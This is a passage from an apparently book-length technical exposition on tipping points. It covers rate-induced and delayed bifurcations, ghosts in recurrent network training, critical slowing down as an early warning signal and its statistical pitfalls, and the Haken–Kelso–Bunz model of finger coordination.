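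In the example, the second system runs 20 times as fast as the first, so it can keep up with the jump. It tips because the attractor it is following vanishes, which makes this a bifurcation rather than rate-induced tipping. But the same jump could exceed the critical rate of a slower second system. Limiting how fast the operator may change λ would not prevent this, because the speed of the jump comes almost entirely from the first system.

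### Learners with moving objectives

A learner faces the same problem if its objective or environment changes while it is still adjusting. Learning proceeds in steps, and *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding equation for the tracking error. Near the target, the error after each step is the previous error, reduced by local recovery, plus the distance the target has moved, plus noise and smaller terms.

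Near a minimum where the loss has curvature k, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηk. If the minimum moves a distance d per step, the learner's lag behind it settles at d/(ηk). With k = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the lag is 0.1. Halving the learning rate doubles the lag, so although a lower rate usually makes training more stable, it also makes the learner more likely to fall too far behind a moving minimum.

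The shape of the loss determines whether the learner can lose the minimum altogether. With a parabolic loss, the pull grows with distance without limit, so faster drift only makes the learner fall further behind. In the two-well landscape, the pull towards the occupied valley never exceeds 0.385, so the learner loses that valley if the landscape keeps moving faster than about 0.385η per step, or 0.00385 when η = 0.01.

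*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes gradient descent as slow and gradual, whereas animals often learn a new rule in a few trials. Slow adjustment makes a low critical rate more plausible, but a given network has a critical rate only if its loss also allows the learner to end up in the wrong basin or make a large excursion.

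*Self-organized stochastic tipping in slow-fast dynamical systems* (2012) applies the idea to an adapting system, a model neuron that adjusts two of its parameters to bring its firing pattern closer to a chosen distribution. The match is good when the learning rate is about 0.01 or less. At rates far above 0.1, the neuron's threshold follows its membrane potential almost instantly and the match fails. The paper compares this change in behaviour to rate-induced tipping, but the comparison is loose because the rate is a fixed setting of the neuron, not the speed at which its surroundings change.

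Suppose an engineer tests the first example at L = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, letting the state settle each time. The system passes every test with a recovery rate of 2. But if L then rises from 0 to 10 at rate 2, the state crosses the boundary when L is about 3.1. A system that is safe at every fixed setting can therefore still tip while the setting changes. In any application, a relevant test has to make the actual change, at the planned speed and over the full distance. Some systems tip only at intermediate rates, so surviving a faster change does not prove that a slower one is safe.

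A sudden switch of objective is the limiting case of a fast change. The outcome then depends on whether the learner's present state lies in the basin of the intended new target. If it does not, smaller steps may help. In the example, the state fails to track the target after a single jump of 10 in L, but it can follow jumps of 1.5 separated by pauses of 2 time units, because it starts each pause inside the new basin and has time to move most of the way back to its target.

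## Delay after an attractor vanishes or loses stability

A system's state can stay where an attractor used to be long after the attractor has vanished or become unstable, so someone who watched only the state would conclude that nothing had changed. In rate-induced tipping, by contrast, the state leaves an attractor that still exists.

### The time spent at a ghost

Reversing the sign of x in the saddle-node normal form and writing r for −m gives

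dx/dt = r + x²

The attractor is now at −√(−r) and the basin boundary at +√(−r), and both vanish when r rises through zero. For positive r, x always increases, but near x = 0 its speed is only about r. Mathematicians call this slow region a ghost.

Crossing a short distance dx takes a time dx/(r + x²). Adding up these times from far below zero to far above it gives the passage time:

∫ dx/(r + x²) = π/√r

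The delay is 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001, where the state spends 294 of those units between −0.1 and 0.1. The delay is almost the same for every state that arrives from well below zero, whereas the length of a chaotic transient after a boundary crisis looks random.

In the tilted two-well system, the upper attractor vanishes at h ≈ −0.385. If h stops 0.001 beyond that value, the state stays near x = 0.577 for about 75 time units before it moves to the other well.

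Pushing the state may not reveal that the attractor has vanished. At r = 0.0001, a state pushed from 0 back to −0.05 returns towards 0, as it would if an attractor were there, and a state pushed forward to 0.05 escapes in 19.7 time units. At r = −0.0001, the attractor still exists, but 0.05 lies outside its basin, so a state pushed there also escapes, in 20.3 time units. Only very small pushes or a long wait would distinguish the two cases.

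### A parameter that keeps drifting

Now let r rise through zero at a steady speed v, so that r = vt. As a rough estimate, the state at time t would take about 1/√(vt) to pass the ghost, so it escapes when t is comparable to that duration. This gives an escape time of about v^(−1/3), when r is about v^(2/3).

The exact calculation substitutes x = −(du/dt)/u, which turns the rule into d²u/dt² = −vtu. The solution that follows the target before the collision is the Airy function Ai(−v^(1/3)t), and x becomes infinite where this function first reaches zero. The overshoot is therefore

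r = 2.338 v^(2/3)

At v = 0.001, the overshoot is 0.023, and the state escapes 23 time units after the attractor vanishes. At v = 0.000001, the overshoot is only 0.00023, but the delay is 234 time units. With slower drift, the state escapes at a parameter value closer to the bifurcation but takes longer to do so.

*Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (Zhu, Kuske and Erneux, 2014) reports that experiments on several physical systems have confirmed the two-thirds power. *Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2023) finds the same power in systems that change in discrete steps.

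Fast vibration shortens the delay. If we add A sin(Ωt) to the rule, x oscillates with amplitude A/Ω, and the average of x² rises by A²/(2Ω²), which has the same effect as a larger r. With A = 2 and Ω = 10, this adds 0.02, enough to cancel most of the overshoot of 0.023. Noise acting on the state can also make the escape happen earlier, as in the tilted two-well system. Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib (2025) find that noise acting on the drifting parameter, rather than on the state, raises that parameter's average value after the bifurcation.

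### Crossing the threshold and coming back

Because escape takes time, an operator who crosses the threshold can sometimes return before the state has gone too far. Suppose r follows the parabola r = R − ct², which peaks at R and stays above zero for a time t_e = 2√(R/c). If c = R², the straight line x = Rt solves the rule exactly, because x² cancels the falling part of r and leaves dx/dt = R. This solution arrives along the target and leaves along the basin boundary, so it separates safe crossings from unsafe ones. It has t_e = 2/√R, and a crossing is therefore safe if

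R t_e² < 4

A peak of 0.01 is safe for less than 20 time units, and a peak of 0.04 for less than 10.

Returning r to the threshold is not enough to prevent escape. In the borderline case with R = 0.01, the state is at x = 0.1 when r returns to zero. If r stopped there, the state would escape within 10 time units. A state slightly behind it avoids escape only because r keeps falling, which makes the basin boundary reappear and overtake the state.

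Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive a general version for slow parabolic changes, d R t_e² ≤ 16. Here d is the squared recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, measured just below the threshold. In the example the recovery rate is 2√(−r), so d = 4. The law holds for shallow crossings. For larger crossings, the safe time falls more steeply with size, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024).

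*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applies the law to simple climate models. Its model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation has a threshold at 4°C of global warming. In one simulation, warming exceeds the threshold by 1°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow falls from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and stays weak. In another, warming exceeds the threshold by 2°C but settles within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakens strongly at first but then recovers.

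In these models, the overshoot is measured as a fraction of the distance between the threshold and the final warming level. A crossing is safe if this fraction is less than 16 times the square of the ratio of the system's recovery time to the time spent above the threshold. With a threshold of 4°C and final warming of 1.5°C, an overshoot of 2°C gives a fraction of 0.8 and is safe for up to about 4.5 recovery times, while an overshoot of 1°C is safe for up to 6.3. Systems that recover slowly therefore allow longer crossings. In the same study, the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation can tolerate centuries above their thresholds, but the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest can tolerate only years or decades.

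These results show that a crossing need not be final, but the safe durations depend on thresholds that the researchers set in advance, and the models leave out natural variability. With such noise, no crossing is completely safe. In the 2017 analysis, tipping is almost certain even when the noise is weak, provided the parameter changes slowly enough relative to the noise.

### Delay at a pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation

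When an equilibrium becomes unstable instead of vanishing, the delay can be much longer. Take the pitchfork rule dx/dt = mx − x³ and let m rise at speed v from −0.5, with x starting at 0.1. While x is small, the cubic term is negligible and ln x changes at rate m. Integrating this growth rate gives

ln(x/0.1) = (m² − 0.25)/(2v)

At v = 0.01, x has shrunk to about 0.0000004 when m reaches zero. It then starts to grow, but from such a small value that it gets back to 0.1 only at about m = +0.5. By then the new attractors are at ±0.71, and x reaches the nearer one within several units of time. A bifurcation that is soft when m is fixed can therefore look like a jump when m drifts.

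The point of departure does not depend on the drift speed v, because a slower drift gives the state more time to move away after the equilibrium loses stability, but also more time to get closer to the equilibrium beforehand. At a saddle-node, by contrast, the overshoot goes to zero as the drift slows.

The distance from the origin in the soft Hopf example obeys the same rule, so without noise it also stays small until about m = 0.5. *Control of Dynamic Hopf Bifurcations* states the general principle that the state departs when accumulated growth matches accumulated decay, up to a maximum delay.

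Noise cuts the delay sharply because it keeps the state from shrinking as close to zero. In the pitchfork example, noise of strength ε spreads the state over a typical distance of √(2ε)(π/v)^(1/4) e^(m²/(2v)) once m is clearly positive. The table uses v = 0.001.

| Noise strength ε | Typical wobble at m = −0.5 | m when the typical distance reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.19 |
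| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 | 0.07 |

Without noise, x would shrink below 10⁻⁵⁵. Noise of one part in ten billion is far larger than that, so it removes more than half the delay.

A constant bias also removes the delay at a pitchfork, because the state then follows the favoured branch smoothly. At a Hopf bifurcation the delay survives even if the equilibrium moves, a difference that *Dynamic bifurcations* calls remarkable. The moving equilibrium keeps disturbing the state, but the state rotates as it evolves, so the disturbances nearly cancel. If the eigenvalues are m ± i, the disturbances leave a residue of about e^(−1/(2v)). Growth multiplies this residue by e^(m²/(2v)), so it reaches order 1 at m = 1. A state that started at m = −0.5 still departs near 0.5, but one that started at −3 departs near 1 instead of 3. Neishtadt calls such a limit a buffer point.

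He also explains that delay at a Hopf bifurcation is guaranteed only if the rule is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Some infinitely smooth but non-analytic rules show no lasting delay. The guarantee also doesn't cover rules with corners, such as those of networks built from max(0, x).

This kind of delay is easier than a ghost to detect by pushing the system. At m = 0.3, a system that has rested near zero looks stable, but a push of 0.01 grows to 0.1 in about 8 time units.

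### How a recurrent network learns to wait

A ghost can also be useful because it delays a system's action. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) studies this in recurrent neural networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. It tries to explain why a network's error can stay nearly flat for much of training and then drop abruptly.

They define a slow point as a state where the network's speed has a local minimum but is not zero. The Jacobian matrix has a zero eigenvalue there. If all the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby states fall quickly into a single slow channel, and the slow point is called a ghost. This definition of a ghost is broader than the usual one because it doesn't require that an attractor ever existed there.

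In the channel, the system can be reduced to one dimension. Expanding the rule along the direction of flow gives a constant term, which is the speed at the ghost, and a quadratic term. There is no linear term because the eigenvalue is zero. If the quadratic coefficient isn't zero, rescaling gives dx/dt = r + x² again, with r equal to the speed at the ghost times that coefficient.

The researchers train this one-variable model on a delayed-activation task. The state starts at x = 0, and the output has to be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The output switches when x escapes, which takes π/(2√r), half the full passage time, because the state starts in the middle of the ghost. The best value of r is therefore

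r* = π²/(4T²)

The error is the difference between the switch time and T, as long as the switch comes before 2T. If r is below r*/4, the switch comes after 2T, and the output stays at 0 up to that point. Small changes in r then leave the error unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot adjust r. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone.

Just outside that zone lies a second difficulty. The slope of the error does not fade near r*. It is 2T³/π² on one side and the opposite on the other, so each update carries r across the minimum. An update of ¾r* takes it from the minimum to the edge of the no-learning zone, which sets the critical learning rate:

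α* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100, the critical learning rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller, or 16 times smaller if the error is averaged over time instead of summed. In simulations that started at 10r* with a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the error dropped abruptly after about 1,500 updates and then oscillated. Learning failed at rates above the critical rate.

### Network state and training

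During a single trial of this model, x is the state, r is a fixed control parameter, and the ghost delays the output. During training, gradient descent changes r, so r becomes the state and the learning rate becomes the control parameter.

The abrupt drop in error comes from the training dynamics. The slope of the error is proportional to r^(−3/2), so it is about 32 times steeper near r* than at 10r*. The network does not go through a bifurcation at that moment, because r stays positive. The no-learning zone also begins while r is still positive, at r*/4, before the saddle-node at r = 0 creates a target that could hold the state permanently.

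The tests in full networks support much of this account. In a rank-one network, the matrix of connections is the product of two vectors, which reduces the dynamics of 100 neurons to one variable. One such network, trained at a low learning rate, formed a ghost as its error dropped. The team found exactly one equilibrium after every round of training, so no bifurcation had created the ghost. Unlike the model, the network eventually escaped the oscillations by sharpening the curvature around the ghost. At a higher learning rate, another network went through a saddle-node bifurcation and stopped learning.

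Results on harder tasks were more mixed. In one task, a rank-two network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay. Its error dropped abruptly twice during a single training run. The first drop came with a bifurcation that created two attractors, one for each response. The second came without a bifurcation, when two ghosts appeared that delayed the responses.

Full-rank networks, whose connections have no such restriction, also formed ghosts. In one example, a ghost delayed the response to one cue, while the response to the other took a longer, curved path. On the delayed-activation task, full-rank networks had a critical learning rate nearly 100 times higher than that of rank-one networks, but they could still get stuck. In one stuck network, most neurons were not saturated, which rules out saturation, a common cause of vanishing gradients.

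The team thinks learning stops because the output is wrong but too confident for small changes to affect it. They tested this on 100 rank-one networks, 48 of which ended up in the no-learning zone. Making the output switch less sharply allowed these networks to learn again. The evidence for this explanation is stronger than the full-rank evidence for ghosts, because the team examined the internal dynamics of only a few full-rank networks. They leave open whether ghosts contribute to abrupt learning in networks without recurrence, and suggest that attention, which gives a model direct access to earlier inputs, may avoid the steep fall in the critical learning rate.

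A network can also produce a delay with a limit cycle instead of a ghost. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks on delay tasks. In their smaller examples, low learning rates tended to produce slow points and higher rates tended to produce limit cycles. One network changed from slow points to a limit cycle during training. Both kinds of network gave the correct output during the trial. Afterwards, the networks with slow points settled at a resting state, while those with limit cycles repeated the whole sequence.

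## Critical slowing down as an early warning

Delay can hide the loss of an attractor from anyone who watches only the system's state. The rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances can give an earlier warning, because it falls towards zero as a local bifurcation approaches. This effect is called critical slowing down. Researchers can measure the recovery rate directly by disturbing the system and timing its return. When they can't do this safely, as with an ocean current, they often look for signs of slower recovery in the fluctuations that noise already causes.

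### What fluctuations reveal about recovery

Let u be a small distance from the target, k the recovery rate and s the size of the noise:

du = −ku dt + s dW

In a short time dt, recovery multiplies u by 1 − k dt. This shrinks its variance V by about 2kV dt, while the noise adds s² dt. The two effects balance when

V = s²/(2k)

The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between one reading and the next. If readings are a time Δt apart, a disturbance shrinks to e^(−kΔt) of its size between them, and the noise that arrives in the meantime is independent of it. The autocorrelation is therefore e^(−kΔt).

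As k falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. For the saddle-node normal form dx/dt = m − x², where k = 2√m, the formulas give these values:

| m | Recovery rate | Variance relative to m = 1 | Autocorrelation at Δt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

The variance only doubles over the first three quarters of the way to the bifurcation, so most of the rise comes late. The formulas also assume weak noise. With s = 0.05 and m = 0.01, a typical fluctuation is 0.08 and the basin boundary is only 0.2 away, so the state may well escape before the variance climbs much further.

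Computing both the variance and the autocorrelation helps because they have different weaknesses. Doubling s quadruples the variance but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, so a rise in variance alone may only mean that the random disturbances have become stronger. The autocorrelation is sensitive to measurement error. If the errors at first have the same variance as the true fluctuations and a better instrument later removes them, the measured autocorrelation doubles although k has not changed. The measured variance halves at the same time, which would expose the false warning.

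### How the analysis can create a signal

An analyst with a single record usually subtracts the trend, computes both statistics in a sliding window, and tests whether they rise. Each step can produce a warning when no bifurcation is near.

The trend matters because a moving target adds to the measured variance. A system with k = 2 and s = 0.1 has a variance of 0.0025. If its target drifts steadily by 0.3 per window, the drift adds 0.3²/12 = 0.0075, so the variance appears to quadruple even though the system recovers as quickly as before. Subtracting too flexible a curve causes the opposite error, hiding a real slowdown by removing the slow fluctuations that indicate it.

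Sliding windows make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A window half as long as the record can give a smooth curve of hundreds of points, but only two such windows fit in the record without overlapping. The estimates also get worse as the bifurcation approaches, because successive readings become less independent. With a hundred readings, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 14% of the variance when the autocorrelation is 0.14, but about 32% when it is 0.82.

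Many studies test for a trend with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of values in which the later one is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so one chance fluctuation can affect many windows in a row and push τ up. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) guard against this by comparing the trend with those of 1,000 artificial curves. They make each one by splitting the real curve into waves, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding the waves up again, which scrambles the trend but preserves the smoothness.

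Even a real upward trend does not necessarily mean that a bifurcation is coming. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a process with steadily growing variance but no bifurcation. Its average τ was 0.87, compared with averages of 0.68 to 0.84 in his seven tests with a bifurcation.

### Tests in yeast, bacteria and seagrass

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, avoided most of these problems by using many copies of the same system. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside the cell, so each cell benefits from its neighbours' digestion, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution, such as one part in 750 for a dilution factor of 750. Dilution acts like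 a death rate, and the dilution factor is the control parameter.

The team started populations at many densities to locate both the stable density and the critical density below which a population dies out. They repeated this at eight dilution factors and found that the two densities moved closer together as dilution increased. Between factors of 500 and 1,600, a population could survive or go extinct depending on its starting density. At higher factors, every population collapsed. The team thus mapped a saddle-node bifurcation by experiment instead of assuming it from a model.

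The team then followed at least 46 settled populations at each dilution factor for five days. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse, and their standard deviation eventually more than doubled. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals 1/k, rose from less than two days to more than a week. These results roughly agree. If the noise stayed the same, a doubled standard deviation means k fell to a quarter, and the longer autocorrelation time implies that it fell to less than a third.

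A separate test showed that the basin of attraction shrank as the dilution factor rose. The researchers added salt for one day, and populations at low dilution factors recovered while those at higher factors went extinct.

This is strong evidence that slowing occurs before a real saddle-node bifurcation, but weaker evidence that anyone could use the slowing to give a warning. The team held each population at a fixed dilution factor and pooled more than 200 readings per setting, whereas a fishery manager has only one population, under conditions that keep changing.

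In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues grew cyanobacteria under light strong enough to inhibit growth. Beyond a critical light level, the population collapses. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances closer to that level, and the autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations rose. They concluded that randomness makes it impossible to predict when a collapse will happen, but that slower recovery might be used to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

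Field studies have also found slower recovery under stress. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* reports that marsh plants took longer to recover where flooding was more severe, both in aerial photographs and after transplantation. It favours measuring recovery directly over relying on variance or autocorrelation. In *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*, researchers cleared patches of a Mauritanian seagrass meadow. Regrowth was six times slower high on the shore, where the plants dry out more, than lower down. But plants may simply grow slowly in harsh conditions, and comparing two places doesn't show that either is close to a threshold. The yeast experiment is more convincing on this point because the team knew where the threshold was.

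### Collapses that happen by chance

Much of the other evidence comes from records of systems known to have collapsed. Dai and colleagues cite reports that variance or autocorrelation rose before abrupt climate changes and before a 1996 power failure in western North America. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why choosing records because the system collapsed can mislead.

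In one study, researchers simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random, at rates that depend only on the population's size. With the parameter values they plot, the population settles near 504 individuals and dies out if it falls below about 250. They held every parameter fixed, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in a random sample of the simulations. A second model showed a similar bias toward rising values.

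The population is pulled back towards 504 throughout its decline, so it needs a quick run of losses to reach 250. Such a run looks highly autocorrelated and raises the variance in the last windows, where an analyst expects the warning to appear.

Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signals were still false alarms, because at the time of the forecast the populations were strongly attracted to the old state and unlikely to collapse. Cutting each record off before the final run would remove the bias, but nobody can tell where that run starts without a model, and an early cut would also weaken real warnings. When they instead fitted a model of an approaching saddle-node, it gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they caution that this doesn't make model fitting immune to the bias.

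Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that escapes caused by noise alone have to be fast, so any signal leaves little time to respond. Boettiger (2012), in *Prosecutor's fallacy*, also cites work by Perretti and Munch on the opposite error, in which ordinary levels of noise hide a signal that should be there.

When collapses are rare, most alarms can be false even without selection bias. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses and in 10% of quiet periods, and one period in a hundred ends in collapse. Then only about 7% of alarms come before a collapse. Data from collapses alone would show the 80% detection rate but not the false alarms.

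### Fast change and coupled systems

The standard statistics assume that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Clarke and colleagues measured how slow the change must be in a simulated system with a saddle-node bifurcation. They expressed the speed of change as ε, the ratio of the system's own time scale to that of the change. They stopped each run 90% of the way to the threshold. With conditions held fixed at that point, the system's recovery rate is about 28% of its starting value, so there is a slowdown to detect.

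They scored each statistic by the chance that it ranks a run heading for the threshold above a run with fixed conditions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistics computed over time beat guessing only when ε was below about 0.1. Reaching even this limit required the best window for each ε, which the team could choose because they knew which runs were heading for the threshold. With a poorly chosen window, the limit fell below 0.01.

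They then simulated a system spread over ten places and computed the variance across those places at a single moment. This method needs no time window, and it kept some predictive skill up to an ε of about 1. It failed when neighbouring places influenced each other so strongly that all ten changed together, because the ten readings then gave no more information than one. Statistics computed across space also gave fewer false alarms than those computed over time when conditions moved away from the threshold.

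These limits matter for attempts to date a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. Taking 50 years as the time scale of climate change, Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that ε for the circulation is between 0.3 and 6. That whole range lies above the limit for statistics computed over time, and they expect ocean circulation to be too coherent for spatial statistics to help much. The estimates are crude and the model is very simple, but they suggest that rising variance in the historical record is a poor basis for dating a collapse. Spatial statistics look more promising for forests, because distant trees fluctuate more independently.

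### Forecasting the threshold

Masuda's method tries to predict the threshold from the variance. Near a saddle-node, k is proportional to the square root of the distance to the bifurcation, so V, which is proportional to 1/k, should grow as that distance to the power −½. Near a transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation, k is proportional to the distance itself, so the power is −1. The method fits both a curve of this kind and a straight line to the variances measured so far. It raises an alarm once the curve fits clearly better than the line three times in a row, and it predicts that the threshold is where the curve becomes infinite.

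He tested it on simulations with 100 readings at each of up to 50 parameter values. It detected between 93% and 100% of approaching bifurcations, depending on the system, and gave no false alarms in 200 runs without a bifurcation. But in half of those 200 runs the variance grew linearly, which is the alternative the method is designed to recognise. A variance that curved upwards for an unrelated reason would be a harder test.

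The predicted location was much less reliable. In a two-well system with its threshold at 3.08, the average prediction was 3.01, but 30% of the predictions missed by more than a tenth of the range the parameter had to cover. In a predator-prey model with a Hopf bifurcation, 79% missed by more than that. When the alarm came early, the predicted threshold tended to be too close. When the noise was correlated over time and the parameter values were unevenly spaced, the method still gave an alarm in 99% of runs, but the predicted thresholds had a standard deviation of 3.9, more than the whole range. The fitted power also varied too much to identify the type of bifurcation. Masuda did not try the method on real data, and he notes that evidence of diverging variance in such data remains limited.

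Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, replace the formula with a neural network. They trained it to estimate how far a system is from its threshold, using about a million simulated tasks, all based on saddle-node, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. Along with a new record, the network can take a few complete histories of the same system, some of which may include a collapse. It compares the new record with these examples without further training.

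They tested it on 15 systems, and the table gives some of the scores on the same scale from guessing (0.5) to perfect (1).

| Test system | Trend in variance | Network, no examples | Network, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated saddle-node | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Simple Atlantic model, bifurcation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Simple Atlantic model, rate-induced | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Compost bomb | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
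| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Water flea populations | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Experiment with a hard Hopf bifurcation | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

On the three data sets that include real observations, the trend in variance was barely better than guessing. The network's advantage on these data sets depends almost entirely on its training examples, and a system that has never collapsed may not provide any. Simulated examples can sometimes replace real ones, and for the water fleas they worked better. But building a simulation good enough for this requires much of the knowledge that a generic warning was supposed to make unnecessary.

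In the rate-induced Atlantic case, both the variance and the network without examples scored about 0.26. They consistently ranked the runs that would tip as safer than those that would not, so reversing their rankings would have been more accurate. The team built the benchmark and chose each method's settings to give the best average over these same systems, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

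### Which losses give this warning

Whether the recovery rate falls beforehand depends on how the target is lost.

| How the system loses its target | Does recovery slow first? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth saddle-node | Yes | Most of the slowing comes late, and noise may tip the system first |
| Transcritical or pitchfork | Yes | A slight bias can stop the slowing short of zero, with no jump |
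| Hopf | Yes | The autocorrelation need not approach 1 |
| Saddle-node at a corner | Not necessarily | The recovery rate can stay constant until the target vanishes |
| Smooth drift | Not necessarily | Poor detrending can make the drift look like rising variance |
| Shock or noise | No | Studying only the systems that collapsed can create a false signal |
| Homoclinic bifurcation or boundary crisis | Not necessarily on the attractor | Only pushes off the attractor may reveal the slowing |
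| Rate-induced tipping | Not in the frozen system | The lagging state recovers more slowly, but a sudden start leaves no time to see it |

Near a Hopf bifurcation, the state rotates as it recovers, which multiplies the autocorrelation by cos(ωΔt), where ω is the speed of rotation and Δt is the time between readings. With ω = 1, the autocorrelation approaches 0.54 for readings one time unit apart and −1 for readings 3.14 units apart. An analyst who waited for it to approach 1 would miss the bifurcation, although the variance would still rise.

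Even when slowing gives a reliable warning, the change that follows may be harmless. Kefi (2013) found in ecosystem models that variance and autocorrelation also rise before gradual transitions. Dai and colleagues similarly note that in an earlier experiment with water fleas, the signals appeared before what was probably a transcritical bifurcation, with no jump.

Slowing also does not show where the system will go next, because k describes the rule only near the present target. The damped pendulum and the tilted two-well system have the same normal form near their saddle-nodes, so their fluctuations grow in the same way, but the pendulum then starts to rotate while the two-well system drops into its other well. If the target is an effective goal, an observer can measure its weakening without learning anything about the goal that will replace it.

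Near a saddle-node bifurcation, fluctuations should skew towards the basin boundary, so they may indicate which way the system will tip. Dai and colleagues measured this skew in yeast populations and found no systematic change, but their simulations suggested they had too few populations to detect one. They knew their populations would go extinct past the threshold because they had started others below the critical density and watched them die out.

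## A bifurcation measured in human finger movement

The yeast experiment located a threshold and found slower recovery before it. Unlike yeast cells, people have intentions, which can be compared with the attractor their behaviour settles into. One well-studied bifurcation in human behaviour occurs in the movement of just two fingers.

People can point both index fingers forward and move them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. This pattern is called antiphase because one finger bends while the other straightens. If they gradually speed up, many people slip at around two cycles per second into the in-phase pattern, in which the fingers move towards each other and then apart.

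Scott Kelso introduced this task in the early 1980s, using a metronome to set the pace. He told people not to intervene if they felt the pattern begin to change. Kelso (2025) lists four results in *The motionable mind*. At a slow pace, both patterns are possible, and the starting movement determines which one occurs. At a faster pace, antiphase switches to in-phase, but not the reverse. Slowing down again doesn't bring antiphase back.

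### An equation for the relative phase

Let p be the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° for in-phase movement and 180° for antiphase. Since p and p + 360° describe the same movement, the rule that gives p's velocity must repeat every 360°. If the fingers are alike, swapping them turns p into −p, so changing the sign of p must also change the sign of its velocity. A smooth rule with both properties is a sum of multiples of sin p, sin 2p, sin 3p and so on.

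The first term alone, −a sin p with a positive, has only one target, at 0°. A second target at 180° requires another term, and the simplest choice gives

dp/dt = −a sin p − 2b sin 2p

This is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation, which Kelso published with Bunz and the physicist Hermann Haken in 1985. The slope of the right-hand side is −a cos p − 4b cos 2p, so the recovery rate is 4b + a for in-phase movement and 4b − a for antiphase. In-phase movement is therefore stable for all positive a and b, but antiphase is stable only while b/a exceeds ¼. In the model, b/a falls as the pace rises.

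Writing p = 180° + u, with u in radians, and expanding for small u near the threshold gives

du/dt = (a − 4b)u + (a/2)u³

Because the cubic term is positive, this is a subcritical pitchfork, and the loss of stability is hard. Two unstable equilibria, where cos u = a/(4b), bound the antiphase basin and move toward antiphase as the pace rises.

Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, took a = 1, b = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25, all per second, as typical values from earlier experiments. In the table, a and the noise stay at these values while b decreases. The last column uses the earlier formula for the variance, which assumes weak noise.

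| b/a | In-phase recovery rate | Antiphase recovery rate | Distance from antiphase to basin edge | Typical wobble in antiphase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 76° | 12° |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 60° | 20° |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 44° | 32° |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 34° | 45° |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0° | none settles |

At b/a = 0.3, the typical wobble is already larger than the distance to the basin edge, so noise should usually cause the switch before antiphase becomes unstable.

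Slowing down makes the antiphase pattern stable again, but the fingers stay in-phase. Unlike the tilted two-well system, this one never jumps back, because the in-phase pattern is stable at every pace.

### Tests of the predictions

A rival explanation is that the brain stores a separate program for each pattern and switches from one to the other once the pace passes some limit. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, compare this to an automatic gearbox. This would explain the sudden switch, but not why antiphase weakens beforehand.

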